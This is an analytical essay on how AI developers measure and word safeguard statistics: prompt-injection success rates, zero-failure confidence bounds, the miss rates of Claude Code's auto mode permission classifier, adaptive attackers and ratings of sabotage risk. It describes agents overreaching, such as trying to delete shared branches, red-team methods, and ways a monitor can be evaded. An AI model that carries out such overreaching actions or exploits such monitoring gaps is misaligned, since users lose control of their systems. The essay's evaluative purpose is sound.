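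All of these readers would also want to know how much damage the successful attacks could do, which neither count measures. For the browser test, Anthropic checked by hand and found that every successful attack was in a low-severity scenario. If the 36 broken coding scenarios were also all low-severity, it would be very useful to say so.

### What zero failures prove

With auto mode on, no attack succeeded in any of the 110 browser scenarios. If the scenarios are treated as independent trials, the 3/*n* rule used for Apollo's tests of Astra gives a 95% upper confidence bound of about 3/110, or 2.7%, on the attack success rate. The rule comes from solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, where *p* is the success rate and *n* is the number of scenarios, using ln 0.05 ≈ −3 and, for small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −*p*.

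For 110 scenarios, the highest plausible rate is 2.7%. The result is therefore consistent with a product in which no scenario of this kind would ever break, or one in which about one in 37 would break within ten attempts.

The attackers made ten attempts at each scenario. Counting every attempt would put *n* at 1,100 and lower the limit to 0.27%, but a developer can do this only if ten attempts at one scenario are as informative as single attempts at ten different scenarios. Anthropic's figures suggest they are less informative. With the probes and auto mode off, 29 of the 1,100 attempts succeeded. They broke ten scenarios, but would have broken about 26 if the attempts had been independent. Attempts at the same scenario evidently tend to succeed or fail together, so the tenth failure in a row adds much less information than the first.

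The 2.7% limit holds for both counts, since an attempt can't succeed without breaking its scenario. To show that fewer than one scenario in a thousand would break, testers would need about 3,000 different scenarios with no failures; running the existing 110 another 30 times wouldn't be enough.

Zero is also a poor basis for comparing models. With auto mode on, Fable 5 failed once in the same test, and for one failure in 110 the corresponding limit is about 4.3%. The difference between one failure and none could easily be luck. The runs without those safeguards are better evidence that the newer model improved, because they produced enough failures to compare. Attackers succeeded 2.64% of the time against Fable 5.1 and 6.04% against Fable 5. A developer might reasonably publish both results for the newer model, the zero because it describes the product as people use it and the 2.64% because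 it shows how much the product relies on the extra safeguards.

As with Apollo's runs, a limit of this kind covers only cases like the ones tested. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) contrasts a commissioned test of auto mode, which reported 0.00% over 72 scenarios, with one researcher's later success rate of roughly 60 to 80% on a small sample. For 72 scenarios the formula gives a limit of about 4%. The researcher's result doesn't contradict that limit, because a new attack is not a random draw from the old ones. Read literally, "0.00%" means a rate below 0.005%, which would take about 60,000 independent attempts without a success to support. "No successes in 72 scenarios, ten attempts each" is only a little longer and doesn't imply such a low rate.

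### Counting the model or the product

A developer also has to decide which model's failures to count. When a blocking classifier triggers on a coding request, Opus 4.8 answers in place of Fable 5.1. In the original coding test without probes, Opus 4.8 answered 95% of the requests that received a valid response, and 9.77% of the attacks on the requests it answered succeeded. Fable 5.1 answered the other 369, and no attack on them succeeded. With the stronger attacker, Fable 5.1 answered 2,826 requests, and again no attack on them succeeded, while roughly nine in ten of the attacks that reached Opus 4.8 did.

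Anthropic could therefore have accurately announced that nobody hijacked Fable 5.1 in a coding task in two tests with thousands of attempts. But this would have misled almost all readers, because people who select Fable 5.1 get an answer from whichever model the classifiers choose. They need the failure rate for the whole system, which is the rate Anthropic reported.

The separate rates still belong in a system card, because engineers can use them to find the weakness. In these tests, a safeguard against misuse made the product more vulnerable to prompt injection by passing work to a model that is easier to hijack. Anthropic says it is working on how its classifiers interact. The effect also varies between tests. On the outside benchmark, where 23% of runs went to an older model, attacks succeeded about equally often whichever model answered.

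The zeros for Fable 5.1 alone call for caution. The 3/*n* rule would put the limit for 2,826 requests at about 0.1%, but the classifier determined which requests reached Fable 5.1 and may have passed along the easier ones. These tests don't show how Fable 5.1 would have handled the attacks that went to Opus 4.8.

### Fixed and adaptive attacks

Gray Swan built the outside benchmark from 1,804 attacks that people had submitted to its public competitions and that worked well across many models. A fixed set like this is easy to rerun, and it suits comparisons because every model faces the same attacks. But real attackers change their methods when a defence stops them. Anthropic warns in the card that fixed sets of known attacks "can provide a false sense of security", since a model may handle those and fail against new ones. The benchmark in the executive summary is a fixed set, although Gray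 Swan updates it as it runs new competitions.

Anthropic's way of keeping the comparison fair also makes the rates look better. Models that competitors targeted tend to do worse on the benchmark, because people often tailor an attack to the model they are attacking. Anthropic therefore reports results only for models that were not targets. This is sensible for ranking models, but it means that Fable 5.1's 0.1% is its failure rate against attacks written for other models, whereas someone who wanted to attack Fable 5.1 would practise on it. The browser test has a similar limitation, since the testers developed those attacks against Opus 4.7 and then used them on its successors.

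In an adaptive test, the attacker learns from what works. Gray Swan's coding attacker, a program that improves through practice on the test scenarios, is only partly adaptive. Gray Swan trained the original version on those scenarios against earlier Claude models and then ran it unchanged against the new ones, so it could not adjust to Fable 5.1's responses.

Which area looks riskier depends on the kind of test. On the fixed benchmark, operating a computer was the weakest area and coding was close to safe. Against the trained attackers, coding was far weaker, with 2.05% of attempts succeeding even in the milder test, compared with 0.07% for operating a computer. The scenarios and safeguards also differed, so the attackers' training may not explain the whole difference. But an administrator deciding which of the two needs human approval would make the opposite choice depending on which results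 they used, and the summary included only the results from the fixed benchmark.

Anthropic argues that the high coding rates overstate the real danger. It calls the conditions "deliberately permissive" because the attacker trains on the same scenarios used in the test and gets many attempts at each. Real attackers usually don't know how their target has set up its agent, and each new attempt makes it more likely that someone will notice them. Anthropic considers the test with the stronger attacker even more permissive and uses it as a stress test.

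Much of this is right, and nobody should read 36 of 40 as a forecast that attackers will hijack 90% of coding projects. But both advantages Anthropic describes are smaller than they sound when anyone can buy the product. An attacker can practice on a private copy with the default settings, where no victim is watching, and then spread the attempts over many victims, each of whom sees only one. The attacker still won't know a particular company's files or custom rules, and the developer may notice a pattern across its users that no single victim could see.

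Real attackers, including criminals and governments, can also improve with practice. The two coding tests give some idea of how much that matters, because they used the same 40 scenarios, model and safeguards, but Gray Swan trained the second attacker for longer and on more varied attacks. The share of successful attempts rose from 2.05% to 12.80%, and the number of broken scenarios doubled. The lower rate is therefore best read as the result for an attacker of a certain skill. The higher rate is not an upper limit either, since someone may build a better attacker next year.

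For a coding product, the developer should lead with the adaptive result and report success both per attempt and per scenario. It can say in one sentence that, with injection probes on, a trained attacker succeeded in about one attempt in eight, and in 36 of 40 scenarios when it could try 200 times. Anthropic can add its reasons for thinking that real attackers are weaker, but readers can't weigh those reasons if it publishes only the rate from the easier test.

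Anthropic plans to make the stronger attacker its main coding test. That will keep the test useful but make the figures harder to compare from one card to the next. A future model could be twice as robust as Fable 5.1 against this attacker and still look worse, because its 6.4% failure rate would be about three times the 2.05% in the September card. Anthropic ran both attackers against four of its models in that card. A developer that changes its test should always run the old and new versions on at least one older model, so that readers can tell whether a higher failure rate comes from a better attacker or a worse product.

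## Saying what was tested and what it is compared with

To use a failure rate, readers need to know which cases the developer tested and what it compared the safeguard with. Anthropic has changed both several times for auto mode, the check that reviews Claude Code's commands in place of the user. It launched auto mode on March 24, 2026 as an optional preview for its Team plan, and published the first miss rates in an engineering post the next day. In a post of August 7, Anthropic made auto mode the default for individual and Team subscribers, and in October it added an update extending the default to most of its other apps. By mid-November, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive sessions started in auto mode on every plan. Statements that Anthropic first wrote for a few volunteers then had to inform almost everyone who used the product.

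### Four miss rates for one check

Anthropic published two miss rates in March and two in August.

| Miss rate | What the check had to catch | Number of cases | Published |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17% | Real overreaching actions from employees' sessions | 52 | March 2026 |
| 5.7% | Synthetic data leaks | 1,000 | March 2026 |
| 11% | Clearly dangerous commands, also shown to paid testers | 1,053 | August 2026 |
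| 7% | An outside red team's attacks, after Anthropic hardened the check | Not published | August 2026 |

The test populations differ in how hard the danger is to see. In an overreaching action, the agent is trying to help but goes further than the user allowed. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" and it tried to delete branches on the shared server. Such an action looks like reasonable problem-solving, so catching it depends on working out what the user meant. The synthetic leaks were generated attempts to send data somewhere it shouldn't go, for instance by putting passwords in a web address. Many were disguised, but a command that posts passwords to an unknown server is suspicious whatever the user asked for. The 5.7% is therefore more relevant to someone who mainly worries about leaks, and the 17% to someone who lets an agent tidy up shared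 projects.

The figures of 17%, 11% and 7% come from different sets of cases, so they don't by themselves show that the check steadily improved, though it may well have. Only the figures from Apollo Research's red-teaming compare two versions of the check on the same attacks. Apollo inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions and gave Anthropic a set of those that had worked. Anthropic then hardened the check, mostly by giving it more information about the environment it protects, and the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

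Those two rates combine attacks Anthropic had seen with others that Apollo held back. On the held-back attacks, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. If the old version missed 12% of the held-back attacks, the new one would miss 0.5 × 12% + 0.02 × 88%, or nearly 8%. So most of the improvement carried over to attacks Anthropic hadn't seen. Anthropic rightly put a warning directly below the 7% figure that it shouldn't be taken as the miss rate on real traffic.

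### How much 52 cases can show

Anthropic called the 17% "the honest number", and it is the only one of the four that comes from things the agent actually tried to do at work. It almost certainly stands for 9 misses in 52, or 17.3%. With so few cases, chance alone could have moved it a long way. A standard way to calculate a 95% interval for a rate, the Wilson interval, is

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

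where *p* is the observed rate, *n* is the number of cases and *z* is 1.96. For 9 in 52 it runs from 9.4% to 29.7%. The check may let through one overreaching action in eleven, or nearly one in three.

The 11% from August falls inside that range, so it isn't evidence that the check improved. The interval for the synthetic leaks, 4.4% to 7.3%, is entirely below that range, so those leaks were probably easier to catch.

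An interval covers only random sampling error, but the way Anthropic collected the 52 actions may also have affected the result. They came from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. The set therefore excludes dangerous actions that nobody noticed, which may also be harder for a classifier to detect. Anthropic also used the same 52 actions to tune its fast first filter and to decide what the classifier could read. Systems usually perform a little better on the cases used to tune them than on new ones. Both effects suggest that the true rate is somewhat above 17%.

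The miss rate also depends heavily on how clear the user's instructions are. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a miss rate of 81.0% in a stress test of 253 state-changing actions from deliberately ambiguous tasks.

In March, Anthropic said it would keep expanding its set of real overreaching actions. The August post gives no new result for that set and doesn't mention the old one, a miss rate of about 17%. The same figure does appear in the post, but as the share of dangerous commands that human testers caught early in a session. The people who joined auto mode in August needed the miss rate more than the March volunteers did. "Missed 9 of 52 real overreaching actions in March" would have been enough, and the 52 would have shown readers that the figure is rough.

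### The study with 1,053 testers

For the August post, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company. They worked on coding tasks in a test environment and approved or refused the agent's commands. They knew that someone was evaluating them but not which behaviour was being studied. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm, because only the text had changed. Anthropic then checked whether auto mode would have blocked the same commands.

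Testers refused 143 of the commands (13.6%), and auto mode blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also reported that auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers approved and allowed six that testers refused. The table's other figures follow by subtraction.

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode let it through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tester refused it** | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| **Tester approved it** | 800 | 110 | 910 |
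| **Total** | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Adding a tester to auto mode would have raised the share of commands caught from 89.0% to only 89.6%, and 110 commands would still have got past both. Testers refused 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked but only 5% of those it missed, which suggests that the commands it misses also look harmless to people. Telling users to watch the agent casually as a backup would therefore achieve very little. They would have to read the commands carefully, and nobody will do that for every command all day, so they need to know which jobs require it.

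The testers in the study weren't working on their own projects, so they had little reason to read a command that deletes files. The owner of those files would probably be more careful. But the testers also knew they were being evaluated, which might have made them more careful, and it is hard to say which effect was larger. Developers on their own projects would have to catch about six and a half times as many dangerous commands as the testers did to match auto mode, so the conclusion that the check beats clicking through prompts probably holds. The 13.6% figure is much less certain than that conclusion, and nobody should quote it as the rate at which developers catch dangerous commands in their own work.

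In *Running auto mode in production*, a companion post from the same day, Vorwerck (2026) wrote that auto mode had spotted danger better than "developers" who reviewed the prompts themselves. The post gives no numbers and doesn't mention a test environment, so a reader would picture engineers working on their own code.

Testers also blocked fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early in the session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. That decline is consistent with research on repeated warnings. But even early on, testers approved about five in six dangerous commands, so fatigue can't be the main explanation. Perhaps they didn't care or couldn't tell that the commands were dangerous, and the study can't distinguish between the two. A second group, told in advance that one prompt might be dangerous, would have shown how well people do when they are trying.

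It would also help readers judge the result to know the false alarm rate and how many different dangerous commands the study used. The false alarm rate matters because a tester who refused every command would have caught 100% of the dangerous ones. The 0.4% that Anthropic published in March is for the check before it was hardened, and the August post has no newer figure. If the study repeated only a few dangerous commands across many testers, then 1,053 overstates the evidence about auto mode, and the 11% depends mostly on which commands someone happened to pick.

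### Careful review or typical review

Between March and August, Anthropic also changed what it compared auto mode with. In the launch post, Anthropic compared it only with a setting that skips all permission checks, and said auto mode reduced the risk without eliminating it. Anthropic gave no rate, but said the check might miss something when the user's intent is ambiguous or when Claude doesn't know enough about the environment to see the risk.

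The engineering post added a second baseline. Anthropic described auto mode as a substantial improvement for people who skipped all checks, and as "arguably a regression" for people who carefully approved every action. Some of the 52 test cases were actions that employees had refused during that kind of careful review, so the human baseline on those cases was necessarily perfect.

By August the question was whether auto mode was at least as safe as "an average user clicking through prompts". The evidence on average users had changed little. Anthropic put their approval rate at 93% in March and 97% in August. But the decision had changed from offering the feature to some people to switching it on for most.

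Typical behaviour is a sensible baseline for that decision, because a company that picks a default should compare what users will do under the new setting with what they would otherwise have done. Many users were hardly reviewing at all. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off, and that 62% of users had at some point either switched them off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude showed them but only 3% of individual permission requests, so they evidently push back when a decision seems worth their time. If Anthropic had compared auto mode with an ideal reviewer, it might have kept a default that protected people less.

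The case for the careful baseline starts with users who know they aren't average. Vorwerck interviewed Chad Kunsman, a cloud engineer at the payroll company Gusto, who leaves auto mode when working on production infrastructure and verifies each of the agent's actions by hand. The 13.6% is irrelevant to his choice. Careful reviewers are also likely to be the people with the most to lose, which is why they review carefully. And if users became twice as careless next year, auto mode would look better against a baseline of typical behaviour without having improved.

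The new default also reached some careful reviewers. Anthropic didn't change the setting for anyone who had deliberately chosen another mode. But manual approval had been the default until then, so people who liked it had no reason to select it. After a notice, they were moved to auto mode along with everyone else who hadn't chosen a mode.

Anthropic has not published a miss rate for careful review, so "arguably a regression" was a judgement, and a reasonable one. In the tester study, the break-even catch rate was 89%, so someone who would catch more than that should keep approving by hand. Someone who would catch half should switch to auto mode, even though they would be far more careful than the testers. It would be fair to tell both people that auto mode catches much more than people who click through prompts, but that Anthropic has not measured it against people who read every command.

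The August post comes close to this in places, but leaves the qualification out of the parts that most people read. Under the title, Anthropic wrote that auto mode caught more dangerous commands than "manual review", without the word "typical". Anthropic does recommend that users still review Claude's actions themselves for "high-stakes changes to production infrastructure", but only in the last paragraph before the credits of a post with a listed reading time of 16 minutes. In March, Anthropic put the equivalent caution directly below the 17%.

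### Two comparisons outside the tester study

Anthropic also examined sessions of real work from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to the use of their data. A model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleted rows in a production database, occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of flagged sessions in auto mode.

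These people were working on their own projects, so the main objection to the tester study doesn't apply. But they chose their own mode. If they kept manual approval for delicate work, as Anthropic advised, manual sessions had more chances to damage a production system. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions. If the safety systems flag auto mode sessions more readily for minor problems, the share that is serious falls even if harm doesn't change. Rates per thousand sessions, flagged or not, would fix this second problem, and Anthropic presumably has the data. The comparison still supports the tester study, because the two have different weaknesses.

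The prompt-injection result in the same post shows how much the choice of baseline matters. Trajectory Labs, an outside tester, made 720 attempts to hijack each of three Claude models with auto mode on, and none succeeded. Zero successes across 72 scenarios is still consistent with a true success rate as high as about 4%. Anthropic compared this result with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, where 5.83% of attempts succeeded even with OpenAI's automatic review on.

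That is useful to someone choosing between the two products. But Anthropic put the result under a heading that credits auto mode with reducing the risk, and that claim requires a comparison with the same Claude models without auto mode. Without it, attacks succeeded 0.09% of the time on average. If that average covers the same three models, it amounts to two successes in 2,160 attempts, so auto mode can have stopped only about two attacks, because the models already resisted nearly all of them. OpenAI's check reduced the attack success rate in this test much more, from 19.03% to 5.83%, although it also had far more successful attacks to stop. Readers can work this out from the figures Anthropic published, but most will think the zero was due to auto mode.

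At a conference the month before, Anthropic's Cat Wu had said of the coming results that "we've pretty much mitigated every attack". Willison, who was on stage and later quoted the remark, accepted that auto mode was better than constant approval prompts but wanted more independent confirmation. He described a malicious software package with instructions to download some model files before running the tests, using a tool that steals the user's data, and couldn't see how any version of auto mode would catch it. One working example would refute "every attack" but not "none of 720 attempts", which covers only the attempts Trajectory Labs tested.

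### What the documentation leaves out

Most users will never read a 16-minute post, so the documentation matters more. In April, *Choose a permission mode*, a page of Anthropic's Claude Code documentation, compared auto mode with both baselines, describing it as offering more protection than skipping all checks but being "not as thorough as manually reviewing each action". By September, the page no longer had that sentence. It still warned that auto mode does not guarantee safety and advised against using it in place of review on sensitive operations.

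The comparison didn't really conflict with the August study, because clicking "approve" on 86% of dangerous commands doesn't amount to manually reviewing each action. Anthropic may have removed it because the two seemed to conflict. The page also lacks a miss rate, so a user who starts there learns that the check can fail but not whether it fails once in ten times or once in ten thousand.

The advice on isolation also changed. At launch, Anthropic recommended using auto mode in isolated environments, where a mistake can't reach anything important. The September documentation lists the isolation needed for hands-off work in auto mode as "None", with a sandbox or container as an extra layer. An improved check might justify this change, but isolation limits the damage from whatever the check misses. Users who stop using isolation because of a lower miss rate should therefore know which miss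 rate Anthropic had in mind.

Users also need to know which actions the check never reviews. It skips file edits inside the project folder, because users can undo them with version control. It also skips commands that a user has already approved with a narrow rule, and Anthropic warns in its configuration guide that such a rule can let through a command with a destructive option. Anthropic offers a setting that sends every shell command to the classifier except removals of critical folders, which are handled separately. For actions that must never happen, it tells administrators to write a deny rule, which blocks the action before it reaches the classifier.

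The October update made auto mode a new default in apps other than Claude Code but gave no miss rate or other figures for those apps. Anthropic was honest about this, stating that the data in the rest of the post applies only to Claude Code. But it also wrote that with auto mode "safe actions go ahead, and risky ones are blocked", which implies that no risky action gets through. Its guide to Claude's browser extension says the same mode blocks "anything it determines to be unsafe". This is literally true, but it would also be true of a check that recognised hardly any danger. Letting Claude send email or fill in forms is quite different from the testers' coding tasks, so users who do this can't assume that the 11% applies.

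### From a miss rate to expected harm

To turn a miss rate into an expected number of misses, users also need the base rate, the share of the agent's actions that are dangerous. If *N* is the number of actions, *b* the base rate and *m* the miss rate, the expected number of misses is *N* × *b* × *m*. If the misses are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − *bm*)ᴺ, which is close to 1 − e^(−*Nbm*) when *bm* is small.

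Suppose a programmer's agent takes 200 actions a day for 250 working days, or 50,000 a year. If one action in 10,000 is dangerous and the check misses 17% of those, the agent attempts five dangerous actions a year on average, and the expected number of misses is 5 × 0.17 = 0.85. The chance of at least one miss in the year is 1 − e^(−0.85), or 57%.

Only the 17% in this example comes from a test. The number of actions and the base rate are assumptions. Users can replace the number of actions with their own count, but they cannot check the base rate, which affects the answer most.

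| Assumed base rate | Dangerous actions a year | Expected misses a year | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 50 | 8.5 | Over 99.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 5 | 0.85 | 57% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.5 | 0.085 | 8% |

Uncertainty in the miss rate matters less than uncertainty in the base rate. With a base rate of one in 10,000, raising the miss rate from 9% to 30% raises the chance of at least one miss from 36% to 78%. Even if Anthropic tested thousands more overreaching actions and narrowed the range for the miss rate to almost nothing, users would still not know whether to expect a miss every month or every decade.

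The same calculation converts the baselines into missed actions per year. With five dangerous actions a year, someone who catches 13.6% of them, as the paid testers did, would miss 4.3. Auto mode, with its 11% miss rate on the same commands, would miss 0.55. A careful reviewer who caught 95% (another assumption) would miss 0.25. For this programmer, switching from clicking through prompts to auto mode prevents nearly four misses a year, while switching from careful review adds about one every three years. Some people will gladly accept that in exchange for not reading 50,000 commands, but someone who runs a hospital's database might not.

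If one miss in five did lasting damage, which again is an assumption, the programmer would suffer such damage about once every six years. The formula also counts each dangerous action separately, but in practice a blocked agent looks for another route, and if that route is dangerous too, the check might miss it.

Anthropic is in a much better position than its users to estimate the base rate of dangerous actions. It could take a random sample of actions from accounts that share their data and have people label which of auto mode's blocks were correct. The base rate is the number of correct blocks per action divided by the share of dangerous actions that the check catches. If reviewers found 83 correct blocks per million actions, and the check catches 83% of dangerous actions, then about 100 actions per million are dangerous, or one in 10,000. The number of blocks alone isn't enough to estimate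 this. Gusto found that about 10% of its sessions included at least one block, but didn't report how many of the blocks had stopped anything dangerous.

Such an estimate would be rough, partly because it depends on the 17%, which is itself uncertain. It would also vary a lot between someone writing a website and someone managing servers. Even so, users would learn more about their own risk from an estimate to the nearest factor of ten, broken down by type of work, than from another decimal place on the miss rate.

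## Choosing words and numbers that readers understand

The wording of a risk estimate, even a rough one, affects how large readers think the risk is. Psychologists have studied this effect for decades, mostly with statements about medicines and climate change. They have rarely tested statements about AI safeguards, but AI developers face the same choices, such as whether to use a word or a number and whether to give a comparison or an absolute rate.

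### Words without numbers

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, gives its probability terms fixed meanings. "Very likely" means a chance above 90%, and "very unlikely" means a chance below 10%. For *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (2009), Budescu, Broomell and Por showed 223 volunteers sentences from an IPCC report and asked what probabilities they thought the authors meant. Some volunteers saw only the words, some could also look up the IPCC's definitions, and others saw a numerical range beside each term.

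Readers interpreted the IPCC's probability terms as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, even when they had the definitions. Their views on climate change also affected their answers. Printing a numerical range beside each term brought the answers closer to the official meaning and to each other. *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (Budescu, Por and colleagues, 2014) reports the same pattern in 24 countries and 17 languages.

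Developers should put the numerical range next to the term that describes the risk. In *Verbal probabilities* (2019), Wintle, Fraser and colleagues tested the scale of probability terms that US intelligence agencies use for their forecasts on 924 people. Participants' interpretations matched the official meaning 32% of the time when the terms had no definitions, and 66% of the time when the range followed each term in brackets. Neither a link to the full table nor a pop-up that appeared under the mouse pointer made a substantial difference. A developer that writes "low risk" and defines "low" on another page should therefore expect most readers to supply their own definition.

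European medicine leaflets have a similar problem. Under European guidelines, a "common" side effect occurs in 1% to 10% of patients and a "rare" one in 0.01% to 0.1%. In *Comparison of two methods of presenting risk information to patients about the side effects of medicines*, Knapp, Raynor and Berry (2004) gave 120 heart patients either the word or the number and asked how likely the side effect was.

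| Side effect | Stated rate | Average estimate from the word | Average estimate from the number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constipation ("common") | 2.5% | 34.2% | 8.1% |
| Pancreatitis ("rare") | 0.04% | 18% | 2.1% |

The numbers helped a lot, but patients who read that 0.04% of people get pancreatitis still overestimated the chance by a factor of about 50 on average. A few very high guesses can raise the average, so the typical patient may have guessed more accurately.

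Both lines of research suggest that readers take words for low probabilities to mean higher probabilities than the writer intended. A developer who calls misses "rare" may therefore frighten people away from a safeguard that would help them. Readers of the IPCC's terms also underestimated high probabilities, so they might think a safeguard that "almost always" works is less reliable than the developer means.

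Wording can also influence a decision without changing the probability it conveys. In *The directionality of verbal probability expressions* (Teigen and Brun, 1999), about nine in ten people recommended a treatment described as having "some possibility" of helping, while about a third recommended one described as "quite uncertain" to help. Readers assigned similar probabilities to the two phrases. Anthropic's description of breaking its cybersecurity safeguards as "extremely difficult (though not impossible)" combines reassurance with a warning, so hopeful and cautious readers can remember different parts of it.

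### What "low" and "very low" mean at Anthropic

Anthropic uses verbal labels for the most serious risk it reports, that a model acting against its developer's intentions contributes to a catastrophe. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) called this risk "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) used nearly the same phrase. Its *Alignment Risk Update* for the model Mythos Preview (April 2026) rated the risk "very low, but higher than for previous models". The label stayed at "very low" even though the risk had risen, so it evidently covers a range, but readers couldn't tell how wide that range was or how close the new model came to the top of it.

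When Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, it rated the risk "low" in the executive summary of the system card but "very low" in the section being summarized. Anthropic corrected the summary on June 25. The assessment had not changed, but to someone who read only the summary, the risk would have appeared to fall by a level in 16 days. The launch post added to the confusion by also using "low" for a different quantity, the amount of misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's automated tests. A model might often misbehave in small ways and almost never contribute to a catastrophe, or the reverse.

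In its August risk report, Anthropic raised the rating to "low". It gave as its reason the recent disclosures about how its models had behaved in cybersecurity tests. In the Fable 5.1 card, which kept the rating, Anthropic explained that the change reflected greater uncertainty, and that its arguments "likely still supported a lower risk designation". So the word now expressed two things, the company's best estimate and its confidence in that estimate. Two numbers would have kept them apart. Anthropic could have written, for instance, that its best estimate was still 0.5% but that it now considered anything up to 5% plausible. (Both figures are invented.)

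Anthropic's risk ratings come without probabilities. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) concluded that "very low", "low" and "medium" have no strict definitions in the August report, so the final rating is partly a matter of feel. He would have been inclined to choose "medium". Anthropic's own usage also varies. In February, it rated three of its four main risks "very low", adding "but not negligible" for two of them, and rated the fourth "low" with substantial uncertainty. Directly below the table of ratings, it called all four risks "low".

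The February report does contain a number, but it measures severity. Anthropic was most concerned about sabotage that would raise the likelihood of a global catastrophe by 50% or more in relative terms. If that likelihood were 2% (again an invented figure), such sabotage would raise it to at least 3%. The label "very low" describes the risk of such an increase, so a reader would be wrong to take it as the chance of the catastrophe itself.

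METR, an outside reviewer that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, came closer to giving "very low" a number. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examined another of the February ratings, for the risk that a model could automate research and development. Anthropic had relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees about whether its model could replace a junior researcher within three months. The lowest answer available was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. METR recommended adding an option closer to "very low", such as a chance below 1%.

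METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but mainly because of other evidence, including months of public use without credible reports of the model automating research. Anthropic's label may have been right, but the question it asked its main witnesses could not distinguish 1% from 49%.

Vague labels are even harder to use when a developer combines them. In the August report, Anthropic treated each type of misalignment risk as a product of three factors: how likely the misalignment is, how much harm it would do, and what share of that harm would get past the company's defences. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, lists Anthropic's ratings for the factors. For misalignment that the company already knows about, the ratings are "high", "low" and "low". The two "low" ratings multiply to 1% if "low" means a tenth, but to 0.01% if it means a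 hundredth, so two people who accept every rating could reach risk estimates that differ by a factor of 100.

The total risk can't be smaller than any one of its parts. As thezvi points out, Anthropic rated the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment "low", so it is hard to see how the arguments could have supported "very low" overall.

Anthropic also raised its rating of the risk its models posed in February from "very low" to "low" after finding that it had run 133 million chats with contractors without its bioweapon filters (The Next Web, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, 2026). It was good of Anthropic to publish this, but without a scale, readers can't tell whether the risk was slightly higher than they had thought or ten times higher.

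Anthropic should print a numerical range, such as "1% to 10% in the next year", beside the label every time, along with the event and the period it covers. Readers could then notice much more easily when a summary doesn't match the section behind it, and outsiders could at least argue with the estimate. There is a decent case against attaching numbers to these labels. Nobody has a record of AI catastrophes from which to calculate a rate, and *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) found that national security professionals became more overconfident when they had to state their own estimates as numbers. A figure such as "0.7%" would also look more precise than the evidence allows, but a wide range implies little precision.

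### Percentages, counts and "1 in X"

A developer who has measured a failure rate needs to choose a format for it. The best-known advice, from Gigerenzer and Hoffrage's *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction* (1995), is to use natural frequencies, which are counts of cases that start from one whole group. In one of the paper's problems, 1% of women have breast cancer, a screening test detects 80% of cancers, and 9.6% of healthy women test positive. Participants had to work out the chance that a woman with a positive result has cancer.

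With percentages, the solution requires Bayes' rule:

0.01 × 0.80 / (0.01 × 0.80 + 0.99 × 0.096) = 7.8%

The chance that a woman with a positive test has cancer is much easier to work out with natural frequencies. Of 1,000 women, 10 have cancer and 8 of those test positive. Of the 990 healthy women, about 95 also test positive. So 8 of the 103 women with positive results have cancer. In the first experiment, 60 students worked through 15 such problems. In the standard version, they reasoned correctly 16% of the time with percentages and 46% of the time with frequencies.

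Later experiments also found that natural frequencies helped, but a smaller share of people answered correctly. *Meta-analysis of the effect of natural frequencies on Bayesian reasoning* (McDowell and Jacobs, 2017) combined results from 35 articles and found about 4% correct answers with probabilities and 24% with natural frequencies. Since most people got the answer wrong even with natural frequencies, a developer who wants users to know what share of its safeguard's alarms are false should publish that share rather than leave users to work it out.

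Percentages may be better for simpler tasks. In *Communicating Data About the Benefits and Harms of Treatment*, Woloshin and Schwartz (2011) randomly assigned 2,944 American adults to see tables of drug data in one of five formats. People understood percentages slightly better than counts out of 1,000, and were noticeably better at working out the difference between two treatments when they saw percentages. This is compatible with Gigerenzer and Hoffrage's finding, because natural frequencies help when readers have to combine a base rate with two error rates. When readers only need to read or compare rates, percentages are shorter and already have a common denominator.

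The evidence is clearer against writing risks as "1 in X", a format in which a larger number means a smaller risk. In *Patients' understanding of medical risks* (1999), Grimes and Snively asked 633 women which of two risks was greater. When the risks were written as 2.6 and 8.9 per 1,000, 73% chose correctly, but only 56% did when the same risks were written as 1 in 384 and 1 in 112. Fable 5.1's failure rates of 2% and 13% against the two coding attackers would become "1 in 49" and "1 in 8". Someone skimming a system card could easily take "1 in 49" for the worse result, whereas the percentages are hard to confuse.

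People also tend to feel that "1 in 200" is a bigger risk than the equivalent "5 in 1,000", as Pighin, Savadori and colleagues found in *The 1-in-X Effect on the Subjective Assessment of Medical Probabilities* (2011). Sirota, Juanchich and colleagues repeated the comparison in *Decisive evidence on a smaller-than-you-think phenomenon* (2014) and found a real but weaker effect. Changing the denominator can mislead people in other ways. In Yamagishi's *When a 12.86% mortality is more dangerous than 24.14%* (1997), students rated a cancer that kills 1,286 people in 10,000 as riskier than one that kills 24.14 in 100.

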